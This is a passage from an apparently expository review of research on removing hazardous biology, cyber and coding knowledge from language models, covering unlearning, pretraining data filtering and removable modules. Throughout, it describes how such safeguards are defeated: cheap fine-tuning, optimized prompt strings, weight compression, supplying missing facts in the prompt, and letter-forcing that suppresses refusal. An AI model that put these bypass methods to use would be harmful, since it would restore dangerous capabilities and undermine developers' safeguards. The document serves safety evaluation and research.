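Multiple-choice questions, the usual format for WMDP, create another problem. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave unedited models the WMDP questions with and without the four options. With the options, Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused, even on questions that it refused in at least six of ten attempts without them, and it answered those questions about as accurately as the rest. The probability of the correct letter rose steeply in layers 15 to 18, while in open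 questions a refusal built up gradually from about layer 11. Disabling the ten components that contributed most to the choice of letter raised the probability that the model would begin a refusal from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. The effect was smaller in Qwen3-8B.

A multiple-choice score therefore mainly measures knowledge and shows little about whether the model would refuse a real request. An open question doesn't show whether the model is refusing or doesn't know the answer. A test of unlearning needs both formats, and the geography results suggest that yes-or-no questions would help too.

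### Removing Perl

Proud and Fram measured skill in Perl by having Qwen3-8B write programs for 33 problems, four times each, and running every program against a set of tests. They also tracked Python and Bash, two other programming languages that the model was supposed to keep. To express the loss of skill they used

normalized loss = 1 − (share solved now / share solved at the start).

One run applied RMU to all 36 layers of the model, which initially solved 93.9% of the problems. The share solved fell slowly at first, then dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% between training steps 367 and 373, raising the normalized loss from 0.52 to 0.88. A developer who wanted to stop at a loss of 0.6, before the edit damaged anything else, would have had at most six steps to do so.

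This was a single run, but another method, RepNoise, fell even faster. RepNoise pushes the model's activations on the target text toward random noise. In each of eight runs, the normalized loss rose from 0.55–0.64 to 0.76–0.93 in a single step. Later in training, the damage to Bash also exceeded the limit.

The probability a model assigns to correct Perl code was a poor guide to how much of the skill it had lost, although it is easier to track because no programs have to be run. When that probability had fallen to a chosen threshold, the RepNoise models had lost most of their ability to write working programs, but NPO models that had passed the same threshold had lost only 8 to 15 percent of it.

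Editing fewer layers made the decline more gradual. Proud and Fram tested several choices of layers, with five runs each, and looked for a "clean stop", a point at which the model had lost at least 56 percent of its Perl performance without exceeding the limits on damage elsewhere. When they edited only layer 6, all five runs had a clean stop. With wider edits, at most two of five did. The choices also differed in which layers they covered and how strongly they changed the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers.

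The researchers had found these stopping points afterwards by going back through saved versions of the model. When they tried to stop five all-layer runs as they happened, three damaged Bash before reaching the Perl target. In a separate group of five runs with Bash added to the retain set, all five still damaged Bash first.

After fine-tuning on eight examples, all five models regained at least half of the performance they had lost to the clean single-layer edits. For instance, a model that had fallen from 0.94 to 0.40 would return to at least 0.67. Proud and Fram could not measure how much a model that had never seen Perl would learn from the same examples, because they had no such model. But eight programs are very few for learning a language, even for a model that knows Python, and the most likely explanation is that most of the skill was still in the weights.

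### Changes that disappear when the model is saved

During training, developers usually store each weight in fp32, a 32-bit format, but they often release the model in bf16, a 16-bit format that can represent far fewer numbers. Converting to bf16 rounds each weight to the nearest number available, so a weight that training changed only slightly may round back to its original value.

Take a weight of about 0.0123. Between 1/128 (0.0078) and 1/64 (0.0156), bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values, about 0.000061 apart. The nearest one to 0.0123 is 0.012329, so this is the value in the released file. Any change smaller than half the spacing, or about 0.00003, disappears when the developer saves the model again. If training raises the weight by 0.00001, to 0.012339, it goes back to 0.012329. If training raises it by 0.0001, to 0.012429, the nearest value is 0.012451 and the change survives. In general,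 a change to a weight w disappears if it is smaller than

2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 8),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. This is between 0.2 and 0.4 percent of the weight.

Unlearning that works by many small changes can look effective during training but be much weaker in the released file, because rounding the weights for saving can erase small changes. In Proud and Fram's first Perl runs with two gradient-based methods, the drop in the probability of correct code was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved bf16 models than in the fp32 versions. Rounding may not explain the whole difference, because the test software also used a different arithmetic precision for the saved models. A follow-up experiment was inconclusive.

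Rounding can also hide a successful attack. After the gentlest fine-tuning on eight Perl examples, 82 percent of the recovered performance disappeared in the 16-bit version. A tester who tried only that attack and checked only the 16-bit model might conclude that the unlearning had held. With a learning rate at least ten times higher, almost all of the measured recovery survived rounding. An attacker can use the higher rate or keep the weights in fp32, so rounding gives no real protection.

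In *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) found a more extreme case in ternary models, whose weights take only three values. One such model, fine-tuned on school mathematics, solved 58.79 percent of problems during training and 0.78 percent after export through its developer's standard software. Much of the fall came from answers in the wrong format. Under a looser rule that accepted the last number in the answer, the exported model scored 47.07 percent. At the developer's recommended learning rate, the export made no detectable difference. The experiment shows how far a released model can differ from the one its makers tested, though it did not involve unlearning.

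Counting the changed weights cannot replace running the released file. Proud and Fram merged eight small fine-tuning updates into bf16 models and found that rounding had erased 37 to 41 percent of the individual changes. Yet the models' behaviour barely changed, and the number of harmful requests they complied with, out of 200, differed by at most eight.

Users also compress open-weight models further, often to four bits per weight, to run them on cheaper hardware. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compressed a Llama-3.1-8B model that had unlearned facts through gradient ascent. Without any new training, the compressed model correctly answered 85.7 percent of the direct questions on which the unlearning had succeeded. A developer should therefore test both the exact file it plans to release and the compressed versions people are likely to make.

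### Multi-step questions and neighbouring knowledge

Qian and colleagues also asked for deleted facts indirectly. If a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, a tester can ask on which continent he held citizenship. To answer by reasoning, the model has to use the deleted fact without stating it. Other questions required it to eliminate alternatives, or to reason backwards from a consequence that is false. The researchers tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and measured

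forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before).

The results depended heavily on the type of question. One method subtracts from the weights the changes that training on the unwanted facts would produce. In Llama-3.1-8B, its forget quality was 63.5 percent on simple chains of facts but 27.6 percent on questions that required backward reasoning. Some methods had a negative forget quality on the backward-reasoning questions, meaning that the model answered them better after unlearning than before.

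Qian and colleagues then tried to recover the answers by sampling many responses, by repeating key words in the prompt, and by compressing the model. The recovery rate was higher for multi-step questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons, often by only a few points. Language models wrote and checked the questions, which may have introduced errors. A correct answer doesn't always require the deleted fact, since a model could guess "Europe" from a French-sounding name. Comparing the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts would show how much of the score comes from such guesses, but forget quality compares the unlearned model only with the original.

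Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) extended the WMDP tests in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. They tried to extract the answers with several kinds of manipulated prompt and recorded the most successful. They also wrote 100 harmless expert questions in biology, and 100 in cybersecurity, on subjects close to the hazardous ones. The table gives percent accuracy for Llama-3-8B after unlearning hazardous biology. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and OrthoGrad avoids weight changes that would affect a set of retained examples.

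| Method | Hazardous questions, asked directly | After the most successful attack | MMLU | Harmless questions on nearby subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |

The four unlearned models perform similarly when asked questions directly. Under attack, SimNPO and OrthoGrad lost most of their effect, while RMU lost very little. Diamant and colleagues credit RMU with robust erasure, but the RMU model also did no better than guessing on harmless biology (last column). Attacks on it may therefore have failed because it could no longer answer biology questions of any kind.

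RMU also damaged Zephyr-7B more than its one-point loss on MMLU suggested. On the new questions, the model's accuracy on nearby biology fell from 98 to 47 percent. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones.

### When an attack fails

A successful attack shows that the protection can be broken with a known amount of effort. If the attack adds no information about the answers, it also shows that the knowledge was still in the weights. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the attack may have been a poor one. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the choice of attack. After a small model was edited to forget a secret, 50 steps of training on unrelated material left the probability of the secret below 0.3 percent, but one step of training on the secret itself raised it above 90 percent. Because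 the second attack gave the model the answer, its success alone would be weak evidence that the secret had remained in the weights, but a classifier could also read the secret perfectly from the edited model's activations.

Two teams can also get different results from the same kind of attack. Łucki and colleagues used an optimized string of characters to raise the biology score of the published RMU version of Zephyr to 53.9 percent. Diamant and colleagues adopted their version of the technique but reached only 36.4 percent on the same model. The lower figure alone would make the protection look considerably stronger.

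Testers can guard against a weak attack by first trying it on a model whose protection they know to be shallow. Proud and Fram did this when they tested a method that tries to locate the parts of a model that store particular facts, so that a developer can delete only those parts. Their attacks recovered less than half of what ordinary RMU had removed, so they did not run them on the new method, where a failed attack would not have shown whether the knowledge was gone. With another method of this kind, the edited models resisted recovery, but so did several models in which the researchers had applied the same edit to randomly chosen features. The researchers therefore could not tell whether locating the knowledge had helped.

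Damage to the model can also make an attack fail. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that some recovered little only because their general behaviour had collapsed. Resistance to attack is therefore meaningful only alongside scores on the skills the model should have kept, including those closest to the one removed.

The opposite mistake is to credit the model with knowledge that the attack supplied. Proud and Fram erased the entries for certain names from a small model's vocabulary, which reduced its recall of facts about them to 6 percent. Copying in the entries from another model raised recall to between 77 and 82 percent. But the same transplant raised recall from 3 to 60 percent in a reference model trained without those names. Much of the knowledge had therefore come with the new entries, so the recovery does not prove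 that the facts had survived elsewhere in the weights.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same caution to relearning attacks. When testers compare how fast an unlearned model and a reference model relearn, they must give both models the same number of examples and training steps, and the same learning rate.

The number of facts tested also matters. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that how accessible deleted knowledge is before an attack predicts how much of it the attack will recover, but not which facts. A tester who checks only a few of the most dangerous facts may therefore pick ones that stay hidden while others return.

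*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for unlearning in finished models, and it follows several of these rules. Its method, like MCU, avoids the directions in which the model's activations vary most. The researchers stopped every method at the same level of damage to the model's performance on ordinary text. They then fine-tuned each model for ten passes over related hazardous material and recorded the worst result. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of each word or word piece in the correct answers to hazardous biology questions rose only from 1.7 to 3.3 percent. An attack designed against the method was less effective than ordinary fine-tuning.

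Sondej and colleagues report that their method reduced this probability, measured after the attack, 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five established methods. The ratio is large partly because the established methods had little effect under the limit on damage. In a test on text about animal abuse, the reduction that survived the attack was only 13 percent. The researchers point out that this compounds over a long answer, so after 50 words the probability of the exact text falls to 0.87^50, or about 0.1 percent, of what it was. But an answer in other words may serve an attacker just as well. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a similar advance with another selective method, which consistently slowed recovery, though strong enough fine-tuning still restored part of the capability.

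Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning applied to a finished model isn't yet enough on its own to justify releasing dangerous open weights. The evidence supports this for the methods they tried, but they didn't test the newer methods RepSelect and MCU. Whether the conclusion holds for those two is an open question, and nobody has yet shown that either can remove a practical skill such as programming.

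### Harmless stand-ins and small models

Harmless targets let researchers publish their methods and run the models' programs without risk, but they may differ from hazardous knowledge in ways that affect the result. The capital of Canada appears in a huge number of documents, while a laboratory protocol may appear in only a few, and the rarer fact could be easier to remove. Perl has so much in common with Python and Bash that it is hard to remove without damaging them, and a hazardous skill in biology might be easier or harder to separate from related skills. Attacking a computer network or producing a pathogen also involves many steps, any of which can fail, whereas each Perl problem needs only one short program.

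Another limit is that Proud and Fram edited only small models, the largest with 8 billion weights. Qian and colleagues found that deleted facts could also be recovered from a model four times as large, though that is still far smaller than the leading models. A larger model might have more room to keep hazardous and harmless knowledge apart, but it might also be better at working out a missing fact from what remains. Failure on small models is a good reason to distrust a method, but a method that succeeds on them would still have to succeed at full size and, under suitable security, with the hazardous material itself.

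Proud and Fram attribute part of the difficulty to the original training, which spreads related concepts across shared weights. They plan to test stronger edits to finished models, and ways of training a model so that each dangerous subject stays in a part the developer can later remove.

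## Leaving hazardous text out of training: the Deep Ignorance models

The usual standard for forgetting is a reference model that never saw the material, which Proud and Fram lacked in their Perl experiment. Whatever such a model can do on the subject must come from somewhere else, such as general reasoning, lucky guesses or the examples a tester has just given it. If an unlearned model does better than the reference model, it probably still holds some of the old knowledge, and if it does worse, the unlearning has probably damaged something else.

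Few academic groups can afford to train a reference model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on a large collection of text and the others on the same collection after filtering out documents about dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. They released the models, so other researchers can use them as reference models. They also wanted to know whether filtering is itself a good safeguard for open-weight models, since an attacker can't uncover knowledge that a model never acquired.

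### How the filter chose documents

Training began with 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general web text. A final phase, called annealing, added another 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. A collection this size contains hundreds of millions of documents. Running a thorough classifier on all of them would take a lot of compute, so the filter works in two stages.

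The first stage is a blocklist. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted key terms such as "pathogen" from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. About 91 percent of documents contained too few of them to need review and stayed in the training data.

A document with two or more blocked terms goes to the second stage, a small text classifier based on ModernBERT. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 198,000 labelled documents, including hazardous papers, ordinary biology papers and general web text. The classifier scores each document between 0 and 1, and the filter discards any that score above 0.0105. The team set the threshold this low because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing hazardous ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter would have removed less than 1 percent of the general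 web documents.

The "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist catches, which was 8.42 percent of the general documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter does the same for the general text but applies both the blocklist and the classifier to the annealing text, where it removed 4.96 percent. Training on filtered text repeated a little of what remained, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

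Filtering added little to the cost. The team estimated the computation for one training run as

8.32 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens) = 8.32 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations.

Building the two-stage filter and applying it to all the text took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83 percent of the computation used to train the model. About half of those operations went to generating training examples for the classifier, which need not take more computation for a larger model.

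### What the filtered models knew

A model can beat random guessing on multiple-choice questions without any knowledge of the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version without showing the model the options together. For this version, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, corrected for the answer's length, and took the most probable one as the model's choice. The table gives accuracy in percent.

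| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, options scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| Everyday events (HellaSwag) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

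The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were scored separately, but nine or ten points better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions. Some hazardous text may have passed the filter, or the questions may still contain clues to the answers. If clues are the reason, the 25 percent expected from guessing is the wrong target for unlearning on such questions, because even a model that never read the material would score higher. In that case, RMU may have damaged some of the models described earlier, which scored close to 25 percent, as well as removing their hazardous knowledge.

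Filtering hardly changed the general scores. The model trained with the weak filter even scored higher on average than the unfiltered one, perhaps because the team replaced the discarded annealing documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the papers in the WMDP forget set. They went through the papers twice, which took about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had generally failed within a few hundred steps, and the filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long. For comparison, the team also attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which, like RMU, trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous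 text. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the lead author's collected posts, O'Brien (2026) reports that the filtered models improved under attack but stayed well below the unfiltered one.

A second attack used only harmless Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, much as RMU did after ten harmless passages, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This is the best evidence that filtering keeps a model from learning hazardous knowledge, rather than hiding knowledge the model already has.

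*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run of ten thousand steps still costs only about $50 in computing, and that an attacker with suitable text could reverse the safeguard for under $100. The second figure may be somewhat low, because the attacked models had not caught up with the unfiltered one, but a longer attack would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the computing is cheap and suggest that the main obstacle is getting the text. Collecting good training material on actual weapons, rather than on the proxy subjects in WMDP, might require experts and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Nobody has measured how much of this material an attacker would need.

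### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

An attacker may be able to get around the filtering without any training by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each that was hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had removed facts about pathogens from the training text, but the models still learned to read and reason about scientific passages from the text that remained.

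This matters most for agents with web access. An agent can look up a missing fact and put the page into its own prompt, so its user doesn't need to know what was missing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that browsing substantially improves the results of OpenAI's models on tests of biological risk.

*Deep Ignorance* played down the problem in a footnote, arguing that a person who can search the web could find the information without a model. By the autumn of 2026 O'Brien had changed his mind. He wrote that he knows how to code but still gets enormous help from a group of AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Agents may help an attacker in the same way, and their planning and troubleshooting could be more useful than the facts. Filtering should therefore protect best when the model works offline or the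 missing information is hard to find online.

A developer that hosts a model can limit the problem because it controls the search tool. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. Users of an open-weight model can attach whatever tools they like.

Circuit breaking partly closes this gap. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking often failed to answer the biology questions even with the abstract in the prompt, because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. The combination also resisted direct manipulation of the activations and prompts containing 16 solved examples better than filtering alone did. But every model's safeguards failed when the testers first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract, and an attacker with the weights can do both.

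The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added the rewritten papers to the annealing text. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology, possibly because the false papers still taught them to guess well on biology questions.

### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic published its own filtering experiments in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of recognising it, from matching a list of names to prompting a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to classify each document. The large model did best on artificial test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of flagged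 documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough computing power to run on the whole training collection.

The team then trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without filtering. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Anthropic describes this as a 33 percent reduction, because it measures from the 25 percent that guessing would give:

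(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33.

Scores on harmless chemistry and biology, general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Filtering reduced hazardous knowledge less than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the unfiltered model had little of it to begin with. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to later work.

In one failed attempt, Chen and colleagues added the large model as a second check on the small one's decisions, and the trained model's score on harmful questions rose slightly. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones on which the large model had done so well. If so, the only reliable way to test a filter is to train a model on the documents it lets through.

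### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole article on hydroponic farming, even if only one sentence mentions salmonella. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens, which a classifier had marked. In one version of the method, the marked tokens stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving the rest of biology.

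They measured the effect by comparing the computation used to train each filtered model with the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, replacing tokens gave a ratio of about 7,000, so an unfiltered model would reach the same level with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents gave a ratio of about 30. Both ratios grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

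The results under attack were more mixed. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical text until they predicted it as well as an unfiltered model. This took 13 times as much text after token replacement as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents, found a far larger advantage. The two experiments used different subjects and measures and compared filtering with different safeguards, so it is hard to say which result is more typical, but the tenfold figure should not be taken as a general property of filtering.

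Refusal training worked on the models with replaced tokens, although some researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject could not learn to refuse questions about it. After the same training as the unfiltered model, these models refused health questions twice as often, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

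Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of a protein's sequence. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, as in Rathi and Radford's experiment. Larger unfiltered models were much better than smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but filtered models made only 36 percent of that gain. Filtering barely changed performance on other proteins.

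Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, full recovery in predicting viral sequences cost between $47 and $79 in computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for very large models. However, most of the relevant sequences are public, which removes the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues were counting on. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data.

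### Filtering in released models

Several developers of open-weight models already filter their training data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out large sets of viral data. OpenAI filtered the training text of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight language model, for hazardous biology, and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been halved, to stop refusing, and found no substantial difference in their biology scores. This shows that a mild reduction may achieve nothing, but it isn't strong evidence against filtering, since a model can learn a great deal from half of a large dataset and the two models differed in other ways.

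In the most ambitious recent case, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026 that it had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the three-trillion-weight class whose weights it planned to publish, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. The company removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) that the model scored 81 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 percent for a version without the precautions. The model still outperformed the company's previous one.

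O'Brien calls these results weak and worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution. The small drop fits the earlier argument that deletion works less well for software than for biology. Outsiders can't easily judge how well any company filters. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, complains in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large developers say almost nothing about how they train their models.

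### Objections and replies

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers can hardly be sure of catching every harmful passage in collections this large, and that a capable model may learn from the few that remain. Rathi and Radford found that labelling errors weaken filtering considerably. Lowering the threshold for discarding text made even a poor classifier effective when they trained for long enough, but it also removed more harmless text.

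One objection to filtering is that it takes knowledge from people with good reasons to want it. The stable general scores in *Deep Ignorance* only partly answer this. When O'Brien and colleagues checked separately for damage to harmless biology, they used high school and college questions and left out virology because it overlaps too much with the hazardous material. A vaccine researcher would probably notice the difference between a filtered and an unfiltered model. The conflict is greater in software. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations check their own programs for flaws, but those organisations would use the ability that Moonshot reduced. Filtering single words removes less harmless text, but it can't help when the attacker and the researcher need the same fact.

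Filtering also gives every user a model with the same abilities. A developer that wants a full version for approved laboratories and a filtered one for the public has to train two models or, as O'Brien and colleagues propose, rely on a restricted database. The next section describes training the hazardous knowledge into a removable module, which is meant to produce both versions from a single run.

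Filtering also cannot fix a model that already exists. If a developer finds a dangerous ability only when testing the finished model, it has to filter the text and train again, and in *Deep Ignorance* training took more than a hundred times as much compute as filtering. One alternative is the distillation method described earlier, in which a new model is trained to imitate an unlearned one. Rathi and Radford note that the new model can match one trained only on harmless text, though the experiments were small. The developer doesn't have to search for hazardous documents with this method, but still has to train a new model.

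## Training knowledge into removable modules: GRAM

A developer that filters its training text needs a separate training run for each version of a model it wants to offer. With four restricted subjects, there are sixteen possible versions, depending on which subjects each one includes. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method the company AE Studio published with Anthropic in July 2026, aims to produce all sixteen from one training run. The model learns each restricted subject in its own small group of weights, which the developer can later delete or switch off. GRAM grew out of two earlier methods for controlling which weights learn from which text.

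### Gradient routing and selective gradient masking

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model uses its weights to predict each next word of a passage. In the backward pass, the training procedure calculates a gradient for each weight, which is how much the prediction error would change if that weight changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Normally every weight can learn from every passage, so knowledge of a subject such as virology spreads through the network.

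Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, added a mask to the backward pass. In simplified form,

change in a weight = −(learning rate) × mask × gradient,

where the developer chooses the mask for each kind of text and each part of the network. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 stops the weight from learning from that passage. The forward pass stays the same, so a weight can help predict a passage without learning from it.

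In one test of gradient routing, researchers trained a small model on children's stories and directed what it learned from stories about forests and trees into extra neurons, which they then deleted. Filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training, worked better when all the forest stories were labelled. When some were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more of what the model had learned about forests than filtering did, though the model also got worse at other stories.

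Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled text builds useful features in the reserved part of the network. Those features then help predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less from it. In another experiment, the researchers directed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's activations. Afterwards, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also closely tied to that position, although no mask had been applied to them.

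Deletion was less selective in a larger model with 0.7 billion weights, where the masks covered 20 virology terms. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the error more on general web text than on the biology papers from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Briefly retraining the model on web text repaired most of this damage. After further training on two biology papers, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text.

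*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reduced this damage with selective gradient masking. The 2024 masks blocked gradients partway through the network, which also disturbed the weights that were supposed to learn. The new method calculates all the gradients normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It also switches off the reserved weights on some of the general text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.

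Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and confined biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They then deleted these parts and fine-tuned the model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model did. This took 350 steps, as it did for a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU, the method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, relearned it in 50. Confining biology also slowed the learning of everything else, as much as losing 5 or 6 percent of the training compute would.

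They also measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the general weights. A model trained on English and Spanish stories saw 144 million tokens of Spanish without a label. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens, so

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from any Spanish that the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

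### One step on virology text and one on general text

Selective gradient masking gives a developer two versions of a model, with and without one subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small module beside it for each restricted subject. The output of the enlarged block is

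core(h) + m₁ × virology(h) + m₂ × cybersecurity(h) + m₃ × nuclear(h) + m₄ × code(h),

where h stands for the activations entering the block and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core and everything else outside the modules make up the general weights. The table shows what happens in training with the settings Roland and colleagues used for real scientific text.

| Text in this step | Share of such steps | Weights that predict | Weights that learn |
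|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | about half | general weights and virology module | both |
| Virology | about half | general weights and virology module | virology module only |
| General | about four-fifths | general weights | general weights |
| General | about one-fifth | general weights and one random module | both |

During training steps on virology text, the general weights already encode English and general science, so the virology module mainly has to learn what they lack. The other three modules are off and learn nothing. Anthropic's public summary, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes the general weights as frozen during these steps, but in this experiment they were frozen only about half the time.

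Switching on a random module during training on general text keeps the model stable. Otherwise, the general weights would always be trained on general text without a module, and switching one on later would disturb them.

After training, the developer can turn each of the four modules on or off, which gives 16 configurations. Producing all 16 by filtering would take 16 training runs.

### The compute ratio

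Roland and colleagues measured how well each model predicts text, but a given difference in prediction error can mean different things in different subjects and at different model sizes. They therefore compared every model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the text:

compute ratio = (steps the baseline needed to reach the same error) / (steps in the baseline's full run).

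Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps, and its error on virology is 3.0 after 10,000 steps and 2.8 at the end. If a GRAM model has an error of 3.0 with its virology module removed, its compute ratio is 0.5. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for the subjects the developer keeps and 0 for those it removes. The ratio can exceed 1 because the researchers fit a curve to the baseline's progress and extend it past the end of the run.

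In this example, an error only 7 percent higher halves the ratio, because error falls quickly early in training and slowly later. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the knowledge is gone. A ratio of 0 can't be reached in practice, since anything that teaches a model English helps it predict virology papers a little.

### Children's stories

The first experiment used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including aliens and deadlines, had their own modules in a model with 26 million weights. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five models on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept only one of them.

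With every module off, GRAM's ratio was 0.69 for alien stories and 0.61 for deadline stories, compared with 0.69 and 0.64 for the filtered model. With the alien module on, the ratio for alien stories rose to 0.99, the same as with filtering. Given the opening of a story about a boy who wakes to a strange whirring sound, the model wrote about a small glowing alien with the alien module and about tiny robots working in the fields without it.

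Some topics were much harder to remove. The ratio for stories about bygone eras fell only to 0.90 with all modules off, and filtering did no better. A model can presumably learn most of what it needs for such stories from the other 44 topics.

The researchers also varied how often the general weights learned from the four topics. When the general weights never learned from them, the ratio was 0.88 for topics kept in the model and 0.69 for topics removed from it. When they always did, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.89. Stricter isolation therefore removes more of a topic but also makes the model worse at that topic when its module is on.

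### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code

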